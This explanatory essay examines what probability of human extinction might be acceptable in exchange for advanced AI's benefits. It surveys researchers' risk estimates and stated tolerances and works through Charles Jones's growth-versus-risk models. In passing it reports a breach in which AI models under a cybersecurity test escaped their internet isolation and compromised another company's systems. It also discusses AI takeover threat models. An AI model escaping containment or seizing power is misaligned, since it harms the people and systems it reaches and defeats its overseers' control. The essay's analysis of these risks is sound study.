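# What Probability of Human Extinction Is Acceptable in Exchange for the Benefits of Advanced AI

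## What the question asks and the terms needed to answer it

Advanced AI could cure most diseases and make people far wealthier, but some of the people who build it think it could also cause human extinction, meaning the death of all humans. Anyone who takes both possibilities seriously has to decide how high a probability of extinction the benefits would justify. The question mostly concerns superintelligence, AI that would far outperform people at nearly every intellectual task.

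The question reached a wide public in September 2026, when the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from the AI company Anthropic, warning that people in the industry believe AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, who still led Anthropic's research on alignment (getting AI systems to do what their makers intend), agreed and put the chance above 10% within ten years, according to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026). Outlook India's *AI Could ‘Kill All Humans’?* adds that Hubinger rated the risk from existing models as low and was worried about future systems that might improve themselves. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* likened Hubinger's statement to Boeing's head of safety announcing a one-in-ten chance that the next generation of aircraft ends in catastrophe. The comparison is fair as a measure of alarm, but a passenger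 can decline to fly without giving up much, and people disagree sharply about whether humanity could forgo advanced AI as easily.

### Estimate, tolerance and action

Hubinger's figure is an estimate of how likely an event is. People in the field call such a number a p(doom). Some of them mean literal extinction by it, while others include the collapse of civilization or the loss of human control, as Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* explains. A risk tolerance is a value judgement about the highest probability of extinction a person would accept for the benefits of AI. Evidence can show that an estimate is wrong but not that a tolerance is, though argument may change a tolerance. A person who has both numbers still has to choose an action, such as building the technology, waiting, resigning or lobbying for a ban.

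Coxon and Hubinger both think AI could kill everyone, but Coxon left Anthropic and Hubinger stayed. They may tolerate different levels of risk, but they could also have made different choices with the same tolerance. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* (Nolan, 2026) reports Coxon's account that people inside Anthropic believe no rival will act as responsibly, so Anthropic has the best chance of building the technology safely. A researcher might accept at most a 1% risk of extinction, and think Anthropic would run a 10% risk and a rival 15%. Both risks exceed that limit, but the researcher may still help Anthropic build the technology first because its risk is lower. A colleague with the same limit and estimates has good reason to resign if they think a public resignation could slow every company down.

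What people do is therefore weak evidence of how much risk they would accept. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) observes that the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI have estimated the chance of doom at about 10–25% yet keep developing AI unabated. They may be willing to accept a one-in-four chance of doom, but they may also believe that somebody else will take the risk whatever they do.

In established risk management, as Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) describe it in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, an organisation sets its criteria for acceptable risk, and for choosing between options such as deploying, delaying or adding safeguards, before it analyses how likely and how severe the harm is. The order matters because anyone who sets a limit after seeing the estimate can choose one that the estimate meets. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) found that AI companies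 did not seem to set limits on risk, and that any limits they had were on model capabilities. A company that states no tolerance for risk still has one in effect, a criticism that *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) makes of a developer whose policy refers only to “appropriate” or “acceptable” risk. The paper asks for a stated maximum, ideally with a probability and a severity.

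Some critics consider the estimates worthless. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and pioneer of the field, has offered 10–20% and has also called all such numbers “gut feeling”, Axios reports. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* also rejects the estimates as a basis for policy. The spread of quoted figures supports this objection, since they run from below 0.01% (the AI scientist Yann LeCun) to 99.99% (the safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy). But people can decide how much risk they will tolerate without knowing how large the risk is. A town can decide that it will not live below a dam with more than a one-in-a-million yearly chance of failing before any engineer has inspected the dam. Without a usable estimate, the town just cannot tell whether its dam meets that limit.

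### What a statement of the gamble must fix

A probability becomes usable once the speaker has specified the event it covers, the period, the precautions assumed, the alternative it is compared with, and the benefits expected in return.

The event a probability refers to matters most, and it is also what speakers most often leave unclear. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has put the chance of something going catastrophically wrong “on the scale of human civilization” at 10–25%. His full remark, quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025), covers harm caused by people, organizations and states as well as failures of the AI itself, so the event is much wider than human extinction. AI takeover is also a wider event than extinction, and Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* offers one guess at the difference. If misaligned AI systems, meaning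 systems that act against their developers' intentions, seized effectively all power, about half of all living people would die in expectation, and extinction would be about 25% likely. On those admittedly speculative figures, a 10% chance of takeover implies a 2.5% chance of extinction by that route.

Hubinger's 10% covers a period of ten years. *The Economics of p(doom)* cites an average forecast, as of March 2026, of 5% for extinction or near-extinction by 2100 on the prediction site Metaculus. A longer period can only raise the probability of an event, so the two estimates differ by more than "10%" and "5%" suggest.

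Safety engineers distinguish inherent risk, the level before any safeguards, from residual risk, the level that remains with safeguards in place. People who estimate the risk from AI often don't say which one they mean. Axios reports that Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who joined OpenAI's board in September 2026, expects humanity to lose control permanently if it builds superintelligence "without more robust alignment". Someone who expects better alignment to arrive in time could agree with him and still think the overall risk is low.

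Surveys have the same problem. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) took a question from a 2023 survey of AI researchers about extinction or similarly severe disempowerment, added the word "unimpeded" in parentheses, and put it to an audience at Harvard. The audience's median answer was in the 40–60% range, compared with 5% among the researchers. The audience had chosen to attend and AI had advanced since the 2023 survey, so nobody can tell how much of the difference is due to the added word.

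The researchers' answers also varied with the wording of the question. The 2023 survey, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), gave each participant one of three versions. The median answer was 10% when the question named human inability to control AI as the cause of the catastrophe, and 5% when it named AI advances in general. Every catastrophe from losing control of AI is also a catastrophe from AI advances, so the narrower event cannot be more likely. Different people answered each version, but the higher median for the narrower event suggests that many respondents had no settled number in mind.

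A risk must also be compared with an alternative. AI developers increasingly report marginal risk, the difference in risk from some baseline. Ziosi and colleagues find that the baselines vary, and include human performance, a company's previous model and a competitor's model. If each release adds only a little risk to the one before, the total risk can grow without anyone noticing. For superintelligence, the alternatives include never building it, building it later, and letting somebody else build it. A 10% risk may look terrible compared with a later launch but tolerable compared with a launch by a reckless rival.

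The benefits also need careful definition, because a person might accept a risk for an end to ageing but refuse the same risk for cheaper software. Only gains that the alternative would not deliver should count. If slower or narrower AI could supply most of the medical progress, only the remainder should count as a benefit of taking the extra risk of superintelligence.

A complete statement might then compare launching superintelligence with the safeguards its developer now plans to launching it twenty years later. The earlier launch would carry a 10% probability that all humans die within ten years of it, in return for medicine that ends most disease two decades sooner. With these terms stated, people who disagree about whether the risk is acceptable would be judging the same gamble.

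### Annual risk, one-time risk and expected deaths

Launching a superintelligence that might turn against people is a one-time risk. Running powerful systems that could escape human control in any given year is an annual risk, which accumulates over time. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* notes that the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls a one-time risk a "step risk" and Toby Ord calls it a "transition risk".

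Comparing the two takes one formula. If the chance of extinction in a year is r, the chance of surviving that year is 1 − r, and the chance of surviving n such years in a row is (1 − r)^n. The chance of extinction at some point in those n years is whatever is left:

1 − (1 − r)^n

A risk of 1% a year for 40 years gives a total risk of 1 − 0.99^40, or about 33%. Multiplying 1% by 40 gives 40%, which is too high because it counts the chance of extinction in years after humanity is already extinct. Even a risk of 0.1% a year comes to about 10% over a century. The formula assumes that the yearly risk stays constant. If the risk peaks around a launch and then falls, an annual average doesn't show when it is highest.

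The table applies this arithmetic and the checklist above to a bare “10%”. The 50% in the fifth row and the 4% in the last row are invented for illustration.

| What the speaker means by “10%” | What it implies |
|---|---|
| Extinction at launch, a single time | 10% chance of extinction |
| Extinction per decade, continuing for 40 years | About 34% over the 40 years |
| Extinction per year, continuing for ten years | About 65% over the ten years |
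| AI takeover, on Redwood Research's guesses | 2.5% chance of extinction |
| Extinction if anyone builds superintelligence, with a 50% chance that someone does | 5% chance of extinction |
| Extinction with AI, where a 4% chance would remain without it | 6 percentage points of added risk |

Expected deaths are the probability of extinction multiplied by the number of people alive. With a world population of about 8.2 billion, a 1% chance of extinction equals 82 million expected deaths. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) cites a figure of about 170,000 deaths worldwide every day, so 82 million is roughly sixteen months of ordinary mortality.

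Few people would consider a 1% chance of extinction as bad as the certain death of 82 million people, and the figure for expected deaths leaves out most of their reasons. It averages two possible outcomes of the gamble, one in which nobody dies and one in which all 8.2 billion people do. A plague that was certain to kill 82 million would leave more than eight billion survivors to rebuild and raise children, while extinction would leave none. Ordinary deaths also fall mostly on the old, while extinction would kill infants with nearly their whole lives ahead. Counting only extinction, however, misses catastrophes with survivors. On Redwood Research's guesses, a 10% chance of AI takeover means about 410 million expected deaths, only half of them from extinction.

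### Break-even risk, background risk and whose interests count

The expected value of a choice is the sum of each outcome's worth multiplied by its probability. A homeowner with a 1-in-500 yearly chance of losing a $300,000 house has an expected loss of $600 a year. Many would still pay $900 a year for insurance, because losing the house would hurt them far more than its dollar value reflects. Expected value therefore depends on how one scores the outcomes, including when those outcomes are extinction and abundance.

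Break-even risk is the probability at which two choices are equally good under a given model. Suppose a heart patient can expect 10 more years of life without an operation and 20 if it succeeds. If the probability of dying in surgery is x, the operation gives an expected (1 − x) × 20 years, which equals 10 when x is 50%. Below 50%, surgery gives more expected years of life, but a patient with young children might still refuse it at 30%. A person's risk tolerance is the highest risk they decide to accept, and it can be lower than the break-even risk calculated from a model.

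Bostrom thinks this patient is a better analogy for humanity than the Russian roulette player, because forgoing superintelligence would not make anyone safe. People would still face background risk, which is the chance of death or extinction if nobody builds advanced AI. McAleese (2022) argues in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* that delay gives researchers more time to make AI safe but also prolongs exposure to dangers such as engineered pathogens, which a well-aligned superintelligence might reduce. Delay therefore tends to lower the total risk when AI is a large part of it, and to raise the total when AI is a small part.

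McAleese weighs one threat to the species against others. The 170,000 daily deaths do not threaten the species, because births replace the dead. Whether they belong on the same scale as extinction depends on whose interests count. The person-affecting view counts only people who exist now, while the impersonal view also counts everyone who could live in the future. If a town buries waste that will start to leak in 300 years, its residents have no reason to pay for a stronger container on the person-affecting view, but they do on the impersonal view. In the case of AI, the person-affecting view treats extinction as the early death of 8.2 billion people who would all die eventually, so a good chance of much longer lives can offset a considerable risk. The impersonal view also counts the loss of every later generation, which ordinary mortality does not cause.

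People base their plans for superintelligence partly on these judgements. A halt plan would stop superintelligence, or delay it for a long time, by agreement or law. The writers Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares want nations to ban advanced AI and the computing infrastructure behind it, and US Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed a ban on superintelligence. A race plan would build superintelligence as fast as possible or before rivals do. Other plans fall between these two. For many settings of the model, Bostrom favours fast development and then a brief pause before full deployment.

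Fishing skippers face a similar choice in a storm. If the harbourmaster closes the port, no skipper loses the catch to a competitor. If the port stays open, a skipper who dislikes the weather may sail anyway because the others will. Superintelligence differs in that one developer's failure could also kill people who took no part in building it, so a developer who abstains is safer only if that slows the others. A developer can therefore consistently want everyone to be stopped and, until that happens, want the most careful developer to lead.

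## What AI leaders and researchers have said they would accept

Many people who build or study AI have said how likely they think a catastrophe is, but very few have said what probability they would accept. Those few each had a specific trade-off in mind, so their figures are hard to apply to other trade-offs.

### The few stated tolerances

In *Why am I not terrified of AI?* (2023), Scott Aaronson defines a "Faust parameter": the probability of existential catastrophe he would accept in exchange for learning the answers to humanity's greatest questions. He thought his own might be as high as 2%. The number drew attention because Aaronson is a theoretical computer scientist who was then working on safety at OpenAI, but it is a poor measure of the extinction risk he would accept for AI's benefits in general. Existential catastrophe is broader than extinction, and the reward he named is knowledge.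 He might accept a different risk for cured diseases or an end to poverty.

Some readers took the 2% for a forecast, and the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz asked why Aaronson's probability of catastrophe was so low. Aaronson replied that he had never given one. He then estimated the probability that the race to build generative AI would play a central causal role in human extinction, which also happened to be about 2%. He thought an existential catastrophe from any cause in the coming century was much more likely, and expected AI to be involved in it somehow, as it would be in everything else.

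In *On being wrong about AI*, from December 2023, Aaronson narrowed the 2% further, to the classic scenario in which a superintelligence wipes people out while pursuing some pointless goal such as making paperclips. He explained, tongue in cheek, that he got the number by taking the geometric mean of what his friends who worry about AI would consider sane, about 50%, and what his other friends would, about 0.1%. The square root of 0.5 × 0.001 is roughly 0.022. This is a weak basis for a forecast, but it has no bearing on the Faust parameter, which describes the trade he would accept.

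Aaronson favoured going ahead with AI research, “with extreme caution”, because he thought the AI race was about as likely to play a central part in saving humanity as in ending it, and perhaps more likely. His stated reason was not that the risk just met his limit, even though the two numbers match.

Eliezer Yudkowsky wants advanced AI banned, yet his figure looks far more permissive. In *AGI Ruin* (2022), he wrote that he would accept a powerful AGI (artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with broadly human-level abilities or better) if it carried out some great engineering task and had a less than 50% chance of killing more than a billion people. He required the engineering task because of how he saw the alternatives.

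Yudkowsky believed that the first AI system capable of killing everyone would almost certainly do so if developers built it with existing methods. They would get no second attempt, because nobody would survive to learn from the first. He thought holding back would not help much, because the necessary chips were everywhere and researchers kept publishing better algorithms. He expected five more developers to be able to destroy the world within two years of the first. An agreement among the leading developers would only delay the catastrophe unless progress in hardware and software stopped worldwide. He described a way out called a “pivotal act”, in which somebody uses a powerful AI to prevent anyone else from building a lethal one. His example was an AI that destroys all the world's GPUs, the chips that AI runs on, though he said he did not advocate this.

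Yudkowsky was therefore comparing an even chance of a billion deaths with the near-certain death of everyone. Someone who would reject a one-in-a-million risk of extinction when a safe alternative existed could make the same choice. He added that a project able to get the danger that low could probably get it below 5% with slightly more effort. His later support for a ban is consistent with this, since a ban that held would provide the safe alternative he thought was missing.

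On a forum for effective altruists, who try to do as much good as they can with their money and careers, the organiser of an informal poll asked how high the probability of doom would have to be before developing AGI became unacceptable. The median answer was 1%. Only five to seven people answered, so we can infer almost nothing from the result about what effective altruists in general think.

The organiser's own answer was 80%. Some of the gap between 1% and 80% comes from what the organiser meant by doom, which included a bloodless takeover by an AI that then makes people much better off but keeps them from settling space. The organiser thought disempowerment without mass death was 60% likely and a catastrophe with mass death 15% likely, and expected even an AI in charge to help end poverty and ageing. About 80% of the 21 people who answered an earlier question did not count disempowerment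 as doom, so for most of them, accepting an 80% chance of doom would have meant accepting that chance of a much worse outcome than the organiser had in mind.

One commenter refused to answer, arguing that any answer of ordinary size names a share of humanity that the respondent is willing to kill in expectation, and that a million deaths and a billion deaths are both monstrous. The organiser replied that billions of people would die in the coming decades without AGI, and that AGI might prevent other disasters such as an engineered pandemic. They disagreed partly about whether the deaths that AI might prevent can offset the deaths it might cause, which a poll cannot settle.

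### Estimates that pass for tolerances

The better-known figures are all estimates of risk, and they cover different events. Axios reports Hinton's estimate as a 10–20% chance that AI causes human extinction, with no time limit. Musk has put the risk as high as 20%, also with no time limit. Amodei told Axios in 2025 that there was a 25% chance of things going “really, really badly”. That includes outcomes other than extinction, so his estimate may imply a lower chance of extinction than Musk's or Hinton's.

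In the 2023 survey of AI researchers, which is often quoted beside AI leaders' statements, the median estimate of the probability of extinction or similarly severe disempowerment within a hundred years was 5%. The mean was 14.4%, nearly three times as high, because a minority gave very high answers. Writers can accurately quote either figure, depending on whether they want to alarm or reassure readers.

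Nolan says Hubinger's figure is close to the median in the same survey's 2022 edition, which was 10% for a catastrophe from losing control of AI. The numbers are close, but Hubinger's claim is much more alarming because it covers only extinction within ten years.

Neel Nanda, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, came closer to stating a limit. In a video testimonial collected by the nonprofit Palisade Research, he put the chance that AI leads to human extinction at 10% or more and called that “ridiculously high”, according to The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk* (2026). He gave no figure he would accept, but his limit is presumably below 10%, at least for AI developed the way companies are developing it now.

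Musk's best-known remark on the subject is harder to interpret. In July 2025, while presenting his company's chatbot Grok 4, he predicted that AI would most likely be good for humanity. He then said he had somewhat reconciled himself to the possibility that it would not be, because “I'd at least like to be alive to see it happen” (Hetzner, 2025, *Elon Musk says even if AI ultimately proves bad for humanity*). This can sound like a willingness to accept any risk, but taken literally it means he would rather witness a bad outcome than miss it. Someone could have that preference and still wish AI had never been developed. Musk was launching a product at the time, so he was helping to develop AI, but his remark does not show whether he would stop it if he could.

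### Coxon and Hubinger

Millions of people saw these numbers through the exchange between Coxon and Hubinger in September 2026, and the claims changed as they spread. Coxon, who had spent three years training models at OpenAI and then Anthropic, gave no probability, but his post gave a deadline of “by the end of the decade” (quoted in The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026), which was about four years away.

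Hubinger agreed with him but gave a period more than twice as long. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes his estimate as “>10% within the next decade”. The claim had changed again by the following afternoon, when *Anthropic Researcher Says There’s 10% Chance of AI Killing ‘All Humans’* (Maxwell, 2026) changed “greater than 10%” to “10%” and added that this was the chance “without proper safeguards”. The estimate Stanciuc quotes doesn't include that condition. Hubinger did say that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and was not clearly on track to find one, so perhaps he expected the safeguards to be inadequate. A reader of the second article could easily have concluded that proper safeguards would solve the problem.

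Neither man said how much risk he would accept. Stanciuc reports that Coxon objected partly to private companies making this decision alone, an objection someone could hold whether the risk was 1% or 50%.

Coxon left two months before his equity in Anthropic would have vested, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). The company was then preparing to go public at a valuation that could approach $2 trillion. Giving up that money is good evidence that he meant what he wrote, and it counters the suspicion that talk of extinction is marketing. It does not show the highest probability of extinction he would accept, since he might also have left if his estimate had been much lower.

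Coxon said he spoke out partly because of the breach in July, when OpenAI models undergoing a cybersecurity test got around the controls isolating them from the internet and compromised systems at the AI company Hugging Face. For *AI insiders fear extinction. Security experts see a familiar fight* (2026), Hall spoke to Artem Dinaburg of the security company Trail of Bits, who regards the incidents so far as security incidents. Dinaburg admits that alignment looks much harder than his own work and declines to predict the future, but thinks better security practice may be the more attainable place to start. He and Coxon could agree on the highest acceptable risk and still recommend different things, because they interpret the same breach differently.

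### What follows from building anyway

A developer who builds AI despite estimating a 20% chance of extinction has accepted that 20% risk only if there would be no risk had she decided not to build it. If she expects others to build superintelligence anyway, she has accepted only the risk her own work adds. If she thinks her presence makes the outcome safer, she could take the job even if she considered no risk of extinction acceptable.

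The philosopher Joe Carlsmith joined Anthropic in November 2025, after nearly seven years at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, to help design the character of its AI model, Claude. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, he puts a double-digit probability on advanced AI "destroying the entire future of the human species", and thinks Anthropic itself has a serious chance of playing an important role in this. Judged only by his conduct, he appears to accept a risk of at least 10%.

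Carlsmith thinks the medical and economic benefits of advanced AI do not justify the risk any developer would run by building superintelligence given current knowledge of safety. He is comparing building it now with building it later. He thinks even an entirely selfish person would probably do better to wait at least a few years while researchers make it safer. He believes humanity will eventually need advanced AI, or something equally capable, to come anywhere near its full potential, so he might accept some risk once further waiting was not worthwhile.

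Carlsmith took a job at Anthropic because he thinks the world is better off with the company in the AI race than without it. A leading AI company can study frontier models, publish evidence of danger and support regulation with unusual credibility, and he expects that to outweigh Anthropic's part in speeding up the race. He is less sure of this than he would like to be. Even if Anthropic did more harm than good overall, he thinks one person's work there could still do good. He rejects the idea that Anthropic should shut down on its own to set an example, because some competitors say they will press on whatever others do. But he would support a coordinated halt until people understand far better how to build superintelligence safely.

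One unpersuaded commenter wrote that the essay read as a full justification for not working at Anthropic, and thought Carlsmith could do more good campaigning for an international treaty. Another replied that he simply weighed the objections and the replies differently. The first commenter has a point, because almost anyone can claim that others will build it anyway, including people who just want the work. Carlsmith acknowledges this, and also that salary, equity and like-minded colleagues could bias his judgement. But a treaty campaigner and an Anthropic employee may both want the risk far below 10% and disagree only about how to get it there.

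The motives of companies are more mixed. Nolan reports that Samuel Marks, who leads Anthropic's Cognitive Oversight team, wrote in September 2026 that AI developers keep building because of commercial pressure and because they fear less responsible competitors. A company that goes ahead for the money risks everyone's lives for benefits that go mainly to its owners and staff, and its conduct is weak evidence of what risk humanity should accept for an end to disease. Outsiders cannot tell a company's motive from its conduct alone.

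The table sets each person's estimate beside any tolerance given with it and what the person has done.

| Who and when | Estimate | Tolerance given with it | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky, 2022 | Near-certain extinction on the course of the time | Under 50% chance of over a billion deaths, from an AI that averts near-certain extinction | Wants advanced AI banned |
| Aaronson, 2023 | About 2% that the AI race is central to human extinction | Up to 2% chance of existential catastrophe, for answers to the greatest questions | Worked on safety at OpenAI and favoured cautious progress |
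| Forum poll | Median 15% for doom | Median 1% as the lowest unacceptable risk, from five to seven answers | Not applicable |
| AI researchers, 2023 | Median 5%, mean 14.4%, for extinction or similar disempowerment within 100 years | None | Varied |
| Hinton | 10–20% for extinction, no period | None | Warns the public |
| Musk | Up to 20%, no period | None, though he wants to be alive to see the outcome | Develops Grok |
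| Amodei, 2025 | 25% that things go “really, really badly” | None | Runs Anthropic and has called for a slower pace |
| Carlsmith, 2025 | Double-digit chance of losing humanity's entire future | No number, but the benefits do not justify the present risk | Joined Anthropic and supports a coordinated halt |
| Coxon, 2026 | AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade, no probability | None | Resigned before his equity vested |
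| Hubinger, 2026 | Above 10% that AI kills all humans within ten years | None | Leads alignment research at Anthropic |
| Nanda, 2026 | At least 10% for extinction, no period | No number, but calls 10% “ridiculously high” | Works at Google DeepMind |

### Evidence that would reveal a tolerance

The simplest way to learn what risk a person would accept is to ask a question that removes competitors from the decision. An interviewer could ask Amodei or Musk to suppose that he alone could decide whether to sign a binding agreement that would stop every developer for twenty years. How low would the probability of extinction have to be for him to decline to sign and let superintelligence go ahead? He could not answer that somebody else would build it anyway. Carlsmith has in effect answered for present conditions by saying that the risk is too high. A leader could answer insincerely, but others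 could then hold the leader to the number.

In July 2026, after the Hugging Face breach, more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to support tools for "deliberately pacing" AI development, according to Fortune (2026). Nolan puts the number above 1,300. The signatories included Anthropic co-founders and OpenAI's chief scientist. At least some of the people leading AI development would apparently prefer to slow down if their competitors had to as well, which suggests that they are taking more risk than they would choose. This is weak evidence, because the signatories gave up little by signing and did not say what level of risk should trigger a slowdown.

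Amodei published an essay that September calling on the industry to “pace the frontier”, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, quickly agreed. Anthropic and OpenAI both released new models the same month, though OpenAI said it had held back a more powerful one. Geoffrey Irving, a researcher who has worked at OpenAI and DeepMind, told Reuters in remarks carried by The Jerusalem Post that the companies' idea of pacing amounts to “don't speed up a lot”, whereas “if you're doing a very dangerous thing, you should just slow down”. He thinks they exaggerate how much of the problem is coordination.

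If Irving is right that rivals are weeks behind and would not stop, a company's failure to slow down is little evidence of how much risk it would tolerate. But if the company could slow down by several months without a less careful rival overtaking it, then it is choosing the risk it runs by not doing so, and its conduct is better evidence of its tolerance than its leaders admit. Outsiders could investigate how large each company's lead is and what it has done with that lead so far.

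Leaders would give stronger evidence of what risk they accept if their company gave up something it could not easily recover. After the summer's incidents, OpenAI and Anthropic both took steps to pause training while they investigated, Nolan reports, but OpenAI also said that on 28 August it had begun training a model significantly more powerful than any it had released. If either company had given up a clear lead when no regulator forced it to and no competitor followed, its leaders would have shown that the risk exceeded their limit. If instead every rival had verifiably stopped and one company kept building while its leaders estimated the risk at 20%, it would then be sound to infer that they accepted that risk, provided they were not simply after the money.

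A person's tolerance for risk should also show in how they respond when their estimate of the risk changes. Suppose a chief executive's estimate rises from 5% to 25% and the company's plans stay the same. Either the executive's limit is above 25%, or the plans never depended on the estimate. To know which, someone would need to have asked the executive beforehand what estimate would make them stop. Carlsmith thinks there may come a time when Anthropic should drop out of the race on its own, and wishes he were more confident that it would. A reader asked him what conditions would make that the right decision, and someone could ask Amodei the same question before the next model is trained.

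## Weighing faster economic growth against extinction

Few leaders have said what risk they would accept, but economists have tried to calculate what risk the benefits of AI would justify. In the best-known attempt, *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), the Stanford economist Charles Jones supposes that AI would raise growth in living standards from the 2% a year that Americans have averaged for 150 years to 10%, and calculates what chance of human extinction would be worth accepting in exchange. His answers range from zero to above 90%, depending mostly on a few assumptions.

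### The price of a year of life

Comparing wealth with survival requires a common unit. Jones derives one from the value of a statistical life, the amount governments consider worth spending to prevent one expected death. In the United States, this is about $10 million. A 40-year-old has perhaps 40 years left, so each year of life is worth about $250,000, or roughly six times the average person's annual consumption of about $40,000.

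Jones writes this multiple as v(c):

v(c) = u(c) / (u′(c) × c)

Here c is a person's yearly consumption, and u(c) is utility, an economist's measure of how good the year is for that person, with death counted as zero. u′(c) is the extra utility from one more dollar of consumption. Dividing u(c) by u′(c) gives the year's value in dollars, and dividing that by c gives the value as a multiple of yearly consumption.

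How fast extra dollars lose their value depends on the curvature of utility, γ. The higher γ is, the less a rich person gains from becoming richer. If today's consumption counts as 1, and v has to equal 6 at that level, Jones's utility functions come out as follows:

- γ = 1 (logarithmic, or log, utility): u(c) = 6 + ln c
- γ = 2: u(c) = 7 − 1/c
- γ = 3: u(c) = 6.5 − 1/(2c²)

With log utility, every doubling of consumption adds 0.69 to utility. With γ = 2, the first doubling adds 0.5, the next 0.25 and the next 0.125, so utility approaches 7 but never reaches it.

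### How long to run a dangerous AI

In the simpler of Jones's two models, AI raises consumption at a rate of g a year while it runs, and carries an annual extinction risk of δ. A planner chooses how many years, T, to run it to maximize everyone's expected utility. For simplicity, Jones assumes that all the risk and all the growth come at once, and that consumption stays constant forever after that. The chance of surviving is e^(−δT), the continuous counterpart of the formula for annual risk given earlier.

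One more year of AI carries a chance δ of ending everybody's life, and each year of life lost is worth v(c). In return it raises consumption by g in all the years that follow. The planner should keep going while δ × v(c) is smaller than g, and stop when

v(c) = g/δ

At 10% growth and a 1% annual risk, g/δ is 10. With log utility, the value of a year of life, v(c), is 6 + ln c. It is 6 today and rises as people get richer, so the planner runs the AI until v(c) reaches 10. This happens when ln c is 4, meaning consumption has grown about 55-fold. At 10% a year that takes 40 years, and the total risk of extinction over that period is 1 − e^(−0.4), or 33%.

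With γ = 2, v(c) is 7c − 1, which reaches 10 when consumption is 11/7 of today's level, a rise of 57%. This takes 4.5 years, after which the planner stops the AI, having accepted a 4% risk of extinction. With γ = 3, the planner runs the AI for 2.4 years, at a risk of about 2%.

If the annual risk is 2%, g/δ is only 5. A year of life is already worth more than that, so the planner never turns the AI on, whatever γ is. The cutoff is an annual risk of 10%/6, or about 1.7%. A planner with log utility would accept a one-in-three chance of extinction if the AI carried a 1% annual risk, but would refuse to start if it carried 1.7%. Jones says his two values of δ are "completely made up". Real estimates of AI risk vary too widely for anyone to use this model to choose between 40 years of AI and none.

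The 33% is the risk the planner has run by the best moment to stop, when expected utility has risen from 6 to about 6.7 (a 67% chance of 10). The break-even risk is higher. If the same planner were offered a 55-fold rise in consumption as a single gamble, it would be 1 − 6/10, or 40%.

### One launch, one risk

Jones's second model is closer to the decision about superintelligence. Launching the AI carries a one-time risk that everyone dies. If people survive, they get faster growth for good. If the planner never launches, ordinary growth of 2% a year continues. Launching gives U(with AI) with probability 1 − δ and zero otherwise, so the break-even risk is

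δ* = 1 − U(without AI)/U(with AI)

U is the utility of everyone in all future years, added up, with later years counting for less. For γ = 2, and with today's population counted as 1, it simplifies to

U = 7/r − 1/(r + g)

The rate r says how quickly the future loses weight in the sum. It equals the planner's impatience, minus the birth rate, plus the death rate. Jones sets impatience minus births at 1% and deaths at 1% a year, which means a life expectancy of 100 years, so r is 2%. The calculation then runs:

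- Without AI (g = 2%): 7/0.02 − 1/0.04 = 350 − 25 = 325
- With AI (g = 10%): 7/0.02 − 1/0.12 = 350 − 8.3 = 341.7
- Break-even risk: 1 − 325/341.7 = 4.9%

Now suppose the AI also cures enough disease to halve the death rate to 0.5% a year, which doubles life expectancy to 200. That lowers r to 1.5%:

- With AI and longer lives: 7/0.015 − 1/0.115 = 466.7 − 8.7 = 458.0
- Break-even risk: 1 − 325/458.0 = 29%

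Jones repeats this for other curvatures, using 1.01 to approximate log utility. He also repeats it for a “singularity” in which consumption becomes infinite on the day of launch.

| γ | 10% growth, same death rate | 10% growth, death rate halved | Infinite consumption, same death rate | Infinite consumption, death rate halved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35.0% | 57.2% | 93.4% | 95.1% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29.0% | 7.1% | 30.4% |
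| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 26.9% |

Surprisingly, with γ = 2, infinite consumption with no medical gains justifies an extinction risk of only 7.1%, hardly more than the risk that 10% growth justifies. Utility today is 6 and its ceiling is 7, so infinite consumption would improve a year of life by only a sixth. Ordinary growth would deliver half of that improvement within about 35 years anyway. If γ is 1 (log utility) or lower, utility has no ceiling, and infinite consumption justifies any risk short of certain extinction. Jones calls that result "unappealing" and takes it as a reason to prefer higher values of γ.

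A fixed ceiling may be too strict. Houlden (2024), in *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’*, reports the economist Philip Trammell's objection that new products may raise the ceiling. For example, the richest person alive a thousand years ago could not buy an antibiotic. If inventions made by AI raised the ceiling from 7 to 8, the break-even risk for infinite consumption would rise from 7.1% to about 19%.

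The ceiling does not apply to longer life, because each added year is worth nearly as much as the last. Jones describes lower mortality and extinction risk as being “in the same units”. Avoiding either cancer or extinction gives a person more years of life, and in the model, only the person's total chance of dying matters. So when AI halves the death rate, the break-even risk stays above 25% even for people who care little about getting richer.

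That benefit depends on how much medicine would lower the death rate without AI. Jones assumes the rate would stay at 1% forever. If ordinary research would lower it to 0.75%, the break-even risk for γ = 2 would fall from 29% to about 18%.

### Low discounting and the growth of population

People who care about the distant future usually want very little extinction risk. Jones tests whether his model supports this view by making the planner more patient, lowering the rate of impatience minus the birth rate from 1% to −0.45%. If AI brings infinite consumption but no medical gains, the break-even risk for γ = 2 drops from 7.1% to 3.1%. It drops because a more patient planner gives more weight to the future that extinction would eliminate, and because later generations will be rich with or without AI.

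When AI also halves the death rate, however, the break-even risk rises from 30% to 91%, and it is also 91% for γ = 3. The increase comes more from the number of people than from the length of their lives. Jones holds the birth rate constant while deaths halve, so the population permanently grows half a percentage point faster each year. After a thousand years there are about 150 times as many people as there would be otherwise, and a patient planner gives nearly all of them full weight.

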